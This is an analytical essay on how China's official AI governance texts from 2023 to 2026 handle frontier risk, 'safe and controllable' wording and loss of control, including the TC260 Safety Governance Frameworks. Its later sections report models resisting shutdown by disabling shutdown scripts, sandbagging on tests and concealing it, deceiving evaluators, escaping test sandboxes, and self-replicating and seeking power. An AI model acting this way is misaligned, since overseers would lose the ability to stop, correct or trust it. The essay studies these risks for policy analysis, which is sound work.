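# How China's international AI proposals treat frontier risk and loss of control

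## The texts and the Chinese terms behind them

Since October 2023 the Chinese government has put forward a series of international texts on how the world should govern artificial intelligence (AI). They are a general initiative, a conference declaration, two action plans, a speech by President Xi Jinping and the founding treaty of a new organisation in Shanghai. China also steered a resolution through the United Nations General Assembly. Much of this material concerns economic development, access to technology for poorer countries and respect for national sovereignty. It also contains passages on safety and on keeping AI under human control, which interest people who fear that very capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe. How significant these passages are depends on the kind of text each appears in and on the meaning of a few Chinese words.

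### Frontier risk and loss of control

Frontier risk is the danger of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks. The harm can come from people who misuse a model or from the model's own behaviour. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Sihao Huang wrote that somebody could, for example, misuse a highly capable model to design a novel biochemical agent.

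Loss of control (in Chinese *shikong*, 失控) means that AI systems act in ways people can no longer direct, correct or stop. An example would be an AI agent that runs a company's computer network, blocks its operators' order to shut down and copies itself to other machines. Chinese writers also use *shikong* for much smaller failures, such as an office agent that deletes the wrong files. Xi (2026) used the word in his Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, when he called for better measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a round of specialist comments on the speech, thought it "probably best understood as the risk of AI systems running afoul", which could cover both serious and minor failures. Neither the speech nor the Chinese initiatives and plans of 2023 to 2025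 define "frontier risk" or "loss of control".

### Seven texts in date order

- October 2023, Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi unveiled it on 18 October at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Foreign Ministry posted the English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), two days later: eleven proposals addressed to all countries, with no legal force.
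- 1 July 2024, General Assembly resolution 78/311. China promoted this resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, the United States among them, as New Atlas reported. It is a recommendation about training, infrastructure and finance for developing countries, and it leaves military AI aside.
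- 4 July 2024, Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. The World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, issued it, and the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, released it, according to TechNode's *Shanghai authorities call for reviewable and trustworthy AI tech* (2024). It is a political declaration without named signatories.
- 27 September 2024, AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced it; China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted five "visions" and ten actions. This is a unilateral offer by China, mostly of training and technical cooperation.
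- 26 July 2025, Global AI Governance Action Plan. The World AI Conference published this one too, and the Foreign Ministry carries the official English, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Its thirteen points are calls to action and bind nobody.
- 16 July 2026, agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed it in Shanghai, Wang Yi for China, as the Foreign Ministry recorded in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It is the only treaty of the seven.
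- 17 July 2026, Xi's speech at the opening of that year's World AI Conference. It states policy at the highest level and has no legal force of its own.

China treats the two conference texts as its own. When a UN commission on science and technology gathered contributions on AI in 2025, China (2025) submitted four texts in Chinese and English: the Initiative, the Shanghai Declaration and both action plans. Xi's 2026 speech lists the Initiative, the UN resolution, the capacity-building plan, an "AI Plus" cooperation initiative and WAICO, but not the Declaration or the 2025 plan. Xi may have left them out only to keep the speech short, but the omission suggests that texts with a minister's or the president's name on them rank higher.

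### What the texts oblige anyone to do

In international law, states are bound chiefly by the treaties they have accepted. Six of the seven texts are not treaties, and their wording reflects this. The Initiative introduces its proposals with "we would like to suggest". The UN resolution's main verbs are "encourages" and "calls upon", and its firmest demand is that the Secretary-General write a report. The 2025 plan opens by "calling on all parties" to act.

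The Shanghai Declaration sounds firmer in English than in Chinese. The English version on the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office website, *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), repeatedly uses "We agree to", along with "We resolve to" and "We decide to", as though the parties had made an agreement. Where the English has "agree" or "resolve", the Chinese often has 愿 (*yuan*), "are willing to", and the Chinese for "We decide to jointly combat" has no verb meaning "decide". It is also unclear who "we" are, since the closing lines look forward to "positive responses from governments", as if governments had yet to join.

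The capacity-building plan is different because it contains promises by China itself. The most definite is to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. That promise can be checked, but it concerns training. On risk, China says only that it "is ready to" share its practices in testing and regulation.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, analyses the WAICO agreement article by article. Article 2 sets out four purposes, the last of which is to address AI risks collectively while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". The functions in Article 3 are mostly those of a development body: matching supply with demand among members, building capacity, aligning strategies and technical standards, and encouraging open-source work, all in the civilian domain. The concrete duty on members that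 Magliveras describes is to pay annual contributions, which a state still owes if it withdraws. Magliveras mentions no duty to test a model, report an accident or hold back a dangerous system.

Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO might one day produce legally binding principles. If its Council fails to reach consensus, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. China has ratified it, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026), a post by an independent writer that relays a Foreign Ministry briefing in November.

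### Who issues them

The Foreign Ministry usually presents China's proposals abroad. It publishes the official English versions, and its minister announced the capacity-building plan and signed the WAICO agreement. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, also posted the Initiative on its site, as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), and the Commerce Ministry reposted it from there. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration released its own initiative on the global governance of AI agents, which DigiChina's contributors discussed alongside Xi's speech.

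A third issuer is the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency. It and other departments released another international action plan on 17 July 2026, the day Xi spoke. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) listed the plan's main subjects as data, computing power, open-source communities, applications and talent, which fit a planning agency's work. So two Chinese plans for international AI cooperation, issued a year apart by different offices, can differ in emphasis without any change of policy.

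Communist Party leaders rank above the ministries. Wang Yi sits on the Party's Political Bureau and runs the Foreign Ministry, and Chen Jining released the Shanghai Declaration as a Party official. Xi's speech carries more political authority than any ministry's plan. It is also unusually good evidence. Arcesati points out that Xi made his richest earlier remarks on AI in closed Political Bureau study sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries, whereas the 2026 speech is available in full in both languages.

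### Official and unofficial texts

All seven texts are official, meaning that they bind the Chinese government or state its position. Universities, companies and associations in China also write about AI governance, sometimes under titles that sound like state policy. For example, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI Governance and the Chinese Solution") is a draft for comment by Alibaba and an institute at Tsinghua University, and it does not commit anyone in government. Xi also used the phrase "Chinese solution" (中国方案) in a 2026 speech for what China contributes to the world in this field, although the official English version leaves it out.

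Some texts are hard to classify as official or unofficial. In July 2024 seven bodies in Shanghai and Beijing launched the West Bund Dialogue, a network on AI safety and governance. Its founding document, the *发起倡议* (2024), lists universities, a state-backed AI laboratory and the government of Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, with research arms of Alibaba and Tencent among the wider group of supporters. A district government does not make foreign policy, so the document counts as unofficial, even though the state plainly approved of it. Essays in the Party's theoretical journals are harder to classify, because they carry Party authority but are addressed to Party members and put no proposal to other states. Sharp language on catastrophic risk in an unofficial text is evidence of what Chinese experts think and are free to publish, not of what China has proposed.

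### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and a system's own failures, and "security" for protection against attackers or hostile states. *Anquan* can mean any of these, as well as public order. For example, the 2023 Initiative makes "ensuring social security" a premise of AI development, where the Chinese phrase, 社会安全, refers to the security of society, not pensions.

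Official translators have to choose between the two words each time, and they have not been consistent. The table shows the same Chinese phrases with their official English translations from different years.

| Chinese phrase | Literal sense | Earlier official English | Later official English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 | *anquan*, reliability, controllability, fairness | "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" (2023) | "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness" (2025) |
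| 安全可控 | *anquan* and controllable | "safety and controllability" (2025) | "secure and controllable" (2026) |
| 发展和安全并重 | equal weight on development and *anquan* | "equal emphasis on development and security" (2023) | "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" (2026) |
| 安全可靠可控 | *anquan*, reliable, controllable | "Safety, Reliability and Controllability" (2024) | "safe, secure and controllable" (2026) |

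The Chinese texts use *anquan* throughout, but the English versions translate it as "security" in 2023, "safety" in 2024 and 2025, and "security" again in 2026. The English in the third row is more misleading. It drops the word "equal" and presents development as the place where safety applies rather than as a rival to safety, which suggests a marked shift of priorities in 2026. In Chinese, Xi repeated the 2023 formula, which puts development and *anquan* side by side on equal terms. In the last row, "secure" translates *kekao* (可靠), "reliable", rather than *anquan*. The opening paragraph of the 2025 plan likewise translates 安全和可靠 as "safe, and secure".

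Huang's commentary on the 2023 Initiative noted that the official English used "security" where earlier Chinese statements had "safety". Huang explained that both words translate *anquan*, but still suggested that the change "could indicate" a shift towards more pragmatic concerns. That was a reasonable guess at the time, since governments choose their English with foreign readers in mind and the Initiative came out two weeks before Britain's AI Safety Summit. Later texts count against it. The Shanghai Declaration, issued within nine months of the Initiative, used "safety" in the same list of four qualities. Huang also observed that the Initiative contained fairly concrete proposals on testing and risk levels, a point that does not depend on the translation.

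Unofficial translations can also differ from official ones. The newsletter Sinocism rendered 安全可控 in the 2025 plan as "security and control", while the Foreign Ministry has "safety and controllability", so two people quoting the same clause in English can seem to disagree about what it says. A change in English wording from one document to the next may come from the translation, so the Chinese texts are better evidence of a change in position.

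Conversely, "AI safety" in the English texts does not always refer to frontier risk. The tenth point of the 2025 plan is about "the governance of AI safety", but a good part of it deals with data security and personal information. China's domestic AI Safety Governance Framework could equally well have "Security" in its English title. The other half of the stock phrase, *kekong* (可控), "controllable", is also ambiguous. Arcesati notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, so it does not necessarily describe a machine that obeys its operators.

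## What "safe and controllable" and "human control" mean

Chinese officials have used *kekong* in AI policy since at least 2017, usually in the trio "safe, reliable and controllable". From 2021 another formula, "under human control", appears beside it in papers for foreign audiences. To an English reader both sound like a promise that a person can always switch the machine off. Often they concern something else, because "control" in these texts has four possible meanings:

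- Technical reliability: the system works as its makers designed it, people can explain and predict its behaviour, and attackers cannot easily subvert it.
- State supervision: public authorities can inspect the system, trace what it did and punish conduct that breaks their rules.
- Supply independence: no foreign company or government can withhold the chips and software on which the system runs.
- Human command: a person decides what the system does and can stop it at any moment.

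In the DigiChina forum, Arcesati wrote that the meaning of "control" can "vary widely" and listed three uses, which correspond to state supervision, the security side of technical reliability, and supply independence. Her list does not include human command, the meaning that matters most for loss of control. The surrounding words usually show which meaning a text supports.

### Reliability and supervision in 2017 and 2019

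The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017 with the aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. In the full translation, DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), the government promises the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" at the end of a paragraph on the uncertainties that AI brings. The Council listed changes in employment, effects on law and social theory, violations of privacy and problems in international relations, and expected large consequences for government management, economic security and social stability. A government would have to manage these disturbances, so the wording fits state supervision best.

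A later passage supports the same reading. To keep AI "secure and controllable", the Council wanted attention to jobs in the near term and to social ethics in the long term. It planned to supervise the whole process from algorithm design to use, hold designers accountable, and impose tougher discipline on companies that abuse data. It also planned test methods, indicators and a shared test platform, which concern technical reliability.

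A third use is less clear. The Council wanted China to occupy the "technological commanding heights" and to ensure that "applications are secure and controllable", but did not explain the second phrase. It could refer to supply independence, though the wording alone does not establish that. Elsewhere in the plan, the Council admitted that China lacked high-end chips and major original results in basic theory, but it did not mention control there.

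The 2017 plan says little about human command. The Council proposed international study of "robot alienation", which it did not define but which probably means machines turning against their makers. The phrase "the human is in the loop" appears, but in a list of research topics, where the aim is to improve performance by combining human and machine intelligence.

In June 2019 a national expert committee on AI governance published eight principles. DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019) translates the heading of the fifth as "Secure/safe and controllable", which gives both senses of *anquan*. An English version on the website of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) uses "safety" alone in its preamble. Under the fifth principle, the committee asked that AI systems improve their "transparency, explainability, reliability, and controllability"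 and gradually become auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy. It also wanted them to be robust and hard to tamper with.

The committee listed controllability as one of several qualities under a heading that already contained the word, and left it undefined. The other qualities are either engineering properties of the system or properties that let an outsider inspect it. The committee did not say who that outsider would be, and nothing in the principle gives anyone the power to stop a running system. Its last principle mentions "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", an early reference to what people now call frontier risk, but calls only for research on them.

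### The stop button, 2021 to 2023

The requirement of human control entered China's proposals through a paper on military AI. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted the paper in Geneva in December 2021 to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms. Li described it as China's first proposal on regulating military AI (Xinhua, 2021). The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) says that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that states must make efforts to ensure "human suspension at any time". It adds that states should treat a human as the "final subject of responsibility" and train operators.

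This is human command in nearly its full sense, with an operator, a way to stop the system and someone accountable if it goes wrong. However, the paper did not define "relevant", and the ministry asked states only to make efforts towards a working stop. Still, the ministry evidently regarded human control as something more than the usual three-word formula. Just before the sentence on weapons, it asked countries to improve the "security, reliability and manageability" of AI, apparently the same three Chinese words translated differently, and then it made a separate demand about human control.

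Li Song returned to Geneva in November 2022 with a paper on AI ethics in all fields. Xinhua (2022) quoted the usual call for AI to be "safe, reliable, controllable". The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) asks governments to make research and development (R&D) bodies refrain from using potentially harmful technologies too early and "ensure that AI is always under the control of humans". The next sentence covers the "security and controllability" of algorithms, for which it lists transparency, explainability and the ability of others to verify, regulate and trace a system. The two terms therefore have different meanings. "Controllability" covers technical reliability and state supervision, while "under the control of humans" is closer to human command.

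Between 2021 and 2022, the wording on human control expanded to cover all AI and gained the word "always". It no longer included the power to suspend a system at any time or a human who bears final responsibility.

In July 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humankind must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments" and that risks beyond human control must not occur. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes these remarks in a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The Global AI Governance Initiative, released three months after Zhang spoke, does not mention a stop button. The Foreign Ministry's English version asks R&D entities to "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

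In the Chinese text that China sent to the UN, the subject of the whole sentence is 研发主体, "R&D entities". These entities are to improve explainability and predictability, make data truer and more accurate, keep AI under human control, and build technology that others can review, monitor, trace and trust. The last four qualities match the list in the 2019 principles. The sentence lists technical reliability, human control and state supervision without ranking them. China addresses supply independence in a separate paragraph, where it opposes disruption of "the global AI supply chain" and does not use the word "controllable".

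The 2023 clause is weaker than the 2022 paper. In 2022, governments were to require developers to keep AI under human control. The 2023 clause addresses developers directly and does not ask governments to make them comply. The 2022 warning against premature use and the passage asking governments to "bear in mind worst-case scenarios" are also missing.

The Chinese wording also leaves open who exercises control. "Human control" translates 人类控制, and 人类 means humankind, not specifically the operator, the company that trained the model, or the regulator. Under this wording, an official who thinks of the state as acting for the people could regard government supervision as human control.

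### "A tool", 2024 and 2025

None of the three texts that followed the Initiative repeats its human-control clause. The Shanghai Declaration comes closest. It calls for using AI to counter the risks of AI "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision". "Supervision" translates 监管, the ordinary Chinese term for regulation by authorities, so the phrase combines human decision-making with state oversight. This requirement applies only to AI used as a safeguard. In the capacity-building plan of September 2024, "safe, reliable and controllable" introduces a paragraph about fairness, common risk assessment and standards under the UN.

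The 2025 Action Plan lists *anquan kekong* as one of six guiding principles, after an orientation towards development and before fairness, without explaining it. The tenth point, on safety governance, partly fills in the meaning with tests and assessments, shared information about threats, emergency response, and management that makes AI services traceable. These measures support technical reliability and state supervision.

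Premier Li Qiang supplied the missing idea in a speech on the day the plan came out, saying that however technology changes, AI "must remain a tool to be harnessed and controlled by humans" (Xinhua, *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework*, 2025). Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter that translated the official summary, has "controlled by humanity" instead, since 人类 can mean either "humans" or "humanity".

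Either version supports human command. A tool makes no decisions of its own, and "however technology changes" extends the demand to future systems. Li's examples of risk were more ordinary. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that he mentioned machine hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), deepfakes and AI proliferation. Only proliferation could plausibly refer to dangerous capabilities, and it could just as easily mean that AI is becoming widespread.

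The clearest wording on supply independence comes from a domestic speech. At a Political Bureau study session in April 2025, Xi called for a "self-controlled, collaboratively operational AI foundation software and hardware system". Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI*, which provides this translation, reads the phrase as a call for independence from foreign suppliers. The Chinese for "self-controlled" is 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*), roughly "independently controllable". *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, supports that reading, since Xi stressed better domestic chips and software.

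In the same session, Xi asked for technical monitoring, risk assessment and emergency response to keep AI safe and reliable, according to PolicyCN's *Politburo studies AI developments*. His speech therefore included two kinds of control, distinguished by the prefix *zizhu*. The compound with *zizhu* does not appear in the four international texts China sent to the UN. When China complains to foreigners about supply, it uses words such as "barriers" and "monopolies".

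### Three test cases

The four meanings are easy to confuse in the abstract. Three hypothetical systems that each fail in a different way show how the meanings differ.

| Case | Technical reliability | State supervision | Supply independence | Human command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model obeys its operator but produces banned speech | Intact | Broken | Intact | Intact |
| A safe model runs on chips that a foreign state can cut off | Intact | Intact | Broken | Intact |
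| A capable agent ignores a shutdown order | Possibly intact | Weakened | Intact | Broken |

A model that writes legally banned text at its operator's request has worked technically, and the operator can shut it down at will. The failure is one of state supervision, and even that may be partial. If the authorities can trace the text to the operator and have it removed, the traceability that the 2019 committee wanted has worked, though only after the fact. What counts as banned also varies by country. In the Initiative, China accepts that AI suppliers must "strictly abide by" the laws of the countries they serve, so the same model could count as controllable in one country but not in another.

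In the case of the foreign chips, the model does what its makers intended, regulators can inspect it, and its operators can stop it. But a foreign government can also stop it, or at least prevent its owners from replacing or expanding the hardware. The system is therefore not "self-controlled" under Xi's wording of April 2025. It is still fully under human control under the wording of the 2022 paper or the Initiative, because control by a foreign government is also human control.

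An agent that ignores a shutdown order is no longer under human command. Whether the refusal is also a technical fault depends on the agent's design. If its specification required it to obey shutdown orders, it is a fault. If its makers trained it chiefly to finish its tasks, the agent may be dependable and robust, and engineers may later be able to explain that it carried on because the order stood between it and its goal. The 2019 list of qualities doesn't rule this out, and resistance to tampering could make it harder for anyone to intervene. State supervision also depends in part on human command. The authorities might have a perfect log of the agent's actions and a company to fine, but an order to switch it off would have to go through an operator whom the agent ignores. Supply independence doesn't help either, since in the worst case a foreign supplier able to cut off the chips might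 be the only party who could stop the agent.

A system can therefore be "controllable" in up to three senses even if nobody can stop it. Of the official wordings from 2017 to 2025, only those that mention humans deal directly with shutdown. These are in the military paper (which covers only weapons), Zhang Jun's remark, the ethics paper, the Initiative, and Li Qiang's "tool" wording.

### Does the clause already cover frontier risk?

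There is a good case that the Initiative's clause on human control covers loss of control over frontier models. The clause applies to AI in general, so it includes the most capable models, and "always" allows no exceptions. It is addressed to developers, who are best placed to prevent a model from escaping control. The same paragraph also calls for testing by level of risk and for AI that people can predict and explain, which is much of what a safety engineer would want to know about a frontier model. An agent that refuses to shut down would violate the clause on any ordinary reading. The general wording will also go out of date less quickly than a list of dangerous capabilities would.

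The context adds some support. Zhang Jun's remark about a stop button came three months before the Initiative, and the ethics paper's discussion of worst-case scenarios came less than a year before it. MIRI takes Chinese statements of this kind as signs of a desire to coordinate on the dangers of AI, and reads Xi's 2026 speech, which includes the phrase "always under human control", as a warning that AI could escape human control. However, MIRI's collection is a selection of promising passages, and it mixes statements by officials with those by scientists such as Yi Zeng, whose warnings of extinction are not government policy. It quotes the Initiative's lines on governance technology and a UN institution but omits the human-control clause.

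Even on the generous reading, the clause covers only part of frontier risk, because a model that follows a terrorist's instructions to help design a pathogen is still under human control. Elsewhere in the Initiative, China addresses misuse by calling for joint action against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised crime, but again does not specify which model capabilities would be cause for concern.

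The main objection is that the clause is not specific enough. It mentions none of the behaviours that would make control fail, such as a model deceiving testers, copying itself to other machines or resisting shutdown. It sets no capability level above which developers must take extra care. It tells developers to ensure control but does not require them to test for it, report failures or hold back a model that fails.

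The evening before the 2025 Action Plan appeared, a group of scientists including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao released a more specific statement, the unofficial Shanghai Consensus on AI safety. According to Geopolitechs' summary, it asks frontier developers to conduct internal checks and obtain outside assessments before deployment. If a model reaches a critical capability, such as helping non-experts make biochemical weapons, its developer should disclose the risk to the government. This proposal is also non-binding, but it specifies a capability, a threshold and a duty, so an outsider could tell whether a company had followed it.

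China's domestic rules don't provide this detail either, though it may belong there rather than in an eleven-point initiative for all countries. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in the DigiChina forum in July 2026 that China still concentrates on the safety of applications and imposes "modest requirements" on foundation models, the general-purpose systems from which companies build applications. But Lu did see a shift in rhetoric as Chinese models approach the frontier.

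Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders have the same danger in mind as foreign safety researchers. She finds it unclear whether they worry about alignment, the problem of making a model's goals match what its makers intended. She points to an essay in the Party's leading theoretical journal, published the day before Xi's speech, which suggests a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power. Under that idea, even a perfectly obedient AI could erode control if people stopped deciding things for themselves. This is a serious concern, but a developer who took it as the meaning of the clause would work on different problems than one worried about an agent that will not shut down.

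I find the objection more convincing about what the 2023 clause commits anyone to, and the generous reading more convincing about what it lets China say later. A Chinese negotiator who wanted to discuss shutdown tests could cite the clause without changing position. The 2021 weapons paper would be a more useful guide for a developer today, because engineers can build and check "human suspension at any time", whereas the 2023 clause leaves each company to decide what control requires.

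## Loss of control in Chinese official texts

Chinese diplomats called for human control over weapons in 2021 and over all AI in 2022. The first official text to describe explicitly how AI might escape that control was the domestic AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, drew up the Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and published revised versions in September 2025 and September 2026.

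The Framework is not binding, but TC260 also writes the technical standards that follow from it. Sheehan and Singer (2025) noted in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment, that TC260 had drafted a list of standards for the first version within four months. They concluded that the second version was aimed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The second version is therefore better evidence of Chinese specialists' concerns than a text written for foreigners would be.

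These documents use *shikong* (loss of control) in both a grave and a minor sense. The grave sense describes a distant scenario in which AI gathers resources and power until nobody can direct or stop it. The minor sense describes a nearer one in which a system or agent does something its operators did not want, and they have to notice, stop it and repair the damage. An agent that resists its operators may be an early step from the minor scenario to the grave one, but the two call for different policies. A company can deal with a misbehaving agent by limiting its permissions and keeping logs, but those measures would do little against an AI that had already spread beyond the company's machines.

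### A word without a settled definition

Chinese specialists have noticed the ambiguity. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, has an entry on *shikong* ("loss of control") by Li Qiang, a scholar of military law (not the premier of the same name). Li found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. In general Chinese usage, Li wrote, it has two dimensions: a thing stops working according to set rules or human wishes, or people lose the ability to manage it.

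Li then combined the two in a definition under which a system is out of control if it fails to pursue the objectives humans intended, or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. An office agent that deletes the wrong files meets the first condition, even if its user can switch it off a second later. An agent that blocks a shutdown order meets the second. The definition has no threshold of severity, so it covers both a minor software failure and the end of human rule.

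The entry also borrows two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" means that the state organises, coordinates or plans the group's operations as well as paying or equipping it. "Effective control" is stricter and requires direct orders for the particular acts. Li suggested applying both to AI by analogy. The choice of test would matter a great deal for agents, because a company that deploys an agent and sets its tasks would probably have overall control, but would often lack effective control if the agent chooses its own steps, even when the agent behaves well. The Chinese promise to keep AI "always under human control" does not specify which test applies.

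### Framework 1.0: the last item on the list

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) sorts risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise in its use. The last risk listed is "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", which falls under "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order. The framework describes an AI that acquires external resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks external power and tries to "seize control from humans".

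The official English says that "there is a risk" of this. Reuters reported more cautiously that the committee said such a development could not be ruled out. The second version uses the same hedge in Chinese (不排除, *bu paichu*), but its English text uses "may". English readers therefore see a slightly more confident prediction than Chinese readers do.

TC260 proposed almost no remedy for loss of control. Its technical measures against ethical risks are to filter training data, check outputs for discrimination, and equip AI in key sectors with emergency controls. Emergency controls could help if an AI system in a power grid failed, but they would not stop a system that had copied itself to machines elsewhere. None of the four numbered principles at the start of the document mentions human control.

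A separate passage on finance, energy, transport and medicine covers the near-term scenario. It lists "loss of control" with degraded performance and interruption as effects that improper use or an outside attack can cause. TC260 did not connect this ordinary failure with future AI that competes with humans for control.

### Framework 2.0: a leap, and a principle

The second version added an earlier step to the far scenario. AI might first undergo a sudden "leap" (跃迁, *yueqian*) in intelligence, beyond what anyone expected, and only then acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. A leap would make the danger harder to manage. Regulators can tighten safeguards as they go if abilities grow gradually, but safety tests done before a leap may not be a reliable guide to the model's behavior after it.

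A new fifth principle mattered more, because principles guide the rest of the document. Its title combines trustworthy application with preventing loss of control. In the English that Tsinghua CISS quotes, TC260 promised to prevent uncontrolled risks "that could threaten the survival and development of humanity" and so keep AI "always under human control". The last phrase nearly matches the human-control clause in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Framework was written to implement. The Initiative left the clause's meaning open, and TC260 tied it to threats to humanity's survival. This is better support for reading the clause as a warning about frontier AI than anything in the Initiative itself.

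The remedies also became more specific. According to Sheehan and Singer, an appendix on trustworthy AI put loss of control first and asked for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the "final decision-making authority". TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for "extreme situations". Developers were to test models regularly for the risk of loss of control. In the English version, developers "will be required" to do so, but the Chinese text printed by Tsinghua CISS has no word for "required", which fits the document's lack of legal force.

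Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explanatory article that the second version had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Hong's examples were weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. Another expert commentary referred to a possible scenario of "AI breaking loose", according to The Straits Times. Neither commentary is policy, but the Cyberspace Administration published the second on its website.

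Sheehan and Singer were more careful about priorities. The document covers nearly thirty risks, and they pointed out that controlling politically sensitive content had driven China's binding AI rules up to then. They expected it to remain prominent. A circuit breaker also works only if the model cannot disable or avoid it.

### Framework 3.0: recursive self-improvement and disobedient models

China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) dates TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) to 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. In the preface, the committee wrote that AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then do the same. It added that whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what humans can foresee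 and control "needs attention and vigilance" (需要予以关注和警惕).

In that warning, TC260 stated the acceleration as a fact but left the loss of control as an open question. This distinction can get lost in English. The summary of Thorbecke's (2026) newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* describes a warning that AI "may show" a self-accelerating trend, but the Chinese phrase 已显现出 means that AI already shows one.

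The preface also describes a different mechanism, in which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. This does not require AI to become self-aware and want power, as the scenario in the first two versions did. The warning is easier to take seriously because developers can measure how much of their research AI is doing, but nobody has an agreed test for self-awareness.

The largest change concerns models that misbehave now. TC260 listed "behaviour that departs from expectations" among the inherent risks of models. To finish a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safeguards. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. In 2024 TC260 placed the acquisition of outside resources in a remote future in which AI competed with humanity, but by 2026 it treated this as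 a flaw in current models.

A box beside this passage gives examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports without naming any company. Some models kept running after being told to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were being tested, deliberately performed worse and concealed this. Some broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real external systems to get a better score. Reuters described two incidents from the summer of 2026 that resemble the last example. In July, OpenAI agents that had escaped intruded on the model platform Hugging Face, and in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a test sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

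TC260 concluded that such behaviour could disable safety constraints and let models evade human intervention. It also saw new challenges for "controllability, interruptibility" (可控性、可中断性) and the validity of safety tests. "Interruptibility" refers explicitly to the ability to stop a system, which the usual three-word formula leaves unclear. The disabled shutdown scripts also cast doubt on the previous year's "one-click control", at least where the model can access the shutdown mechanism.

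Another passage extends the idea to cyberattacks. An agent with a legitimate task may overstep the rules, form its own intention to attack and carry it out. According to a second box, advanced models in research and tests have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broken through test limits and connected to outside networks. In these cases nobody has told the model to attack, and the danger comes from the means it chooses to pursue a harmless goal.

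Yet the fifth principle became more modest in one respect, as it no longer mentions human survival. In the second version it was about loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival. In the third, it is about better preventing "loss of control of agents' behaviour and other prominent risks". The first principle does list human survival among the things that risks may endanger, alongside citizens' rights, the public interest and national security. TC260 therefore still recognises the threat to human survival, but now uses "preventing loss of control" to refer to a nearer-term problem.

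The document's structure also separates the two. It lists models that deceive testers under inherent risks, and the possibility of AI "escaping human control" (脱离人类控制, *tuoli renlei kongzhi*) under secondary or "derivative" risks, together with effects on society, the environment and ethics. The second version used the same Chinese phrase for its far scenario. So TC260 has a specific phrase for AI escaping human control, and often uses the broader *shikong* for other failures. The official English translates the specific phrase as "loss of human control", which blurs the difference.

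The table lists uses of the "loss of control" wording that do not mean AI escaping humanity.

| Text | What goes out of control | Quoted or reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0, 2024 | A system in transport, medicine or finance, after misuse or an attack | TC260 |
| Framework 2.0, 2025 | Knowledge of how to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Tsinghua CISS |
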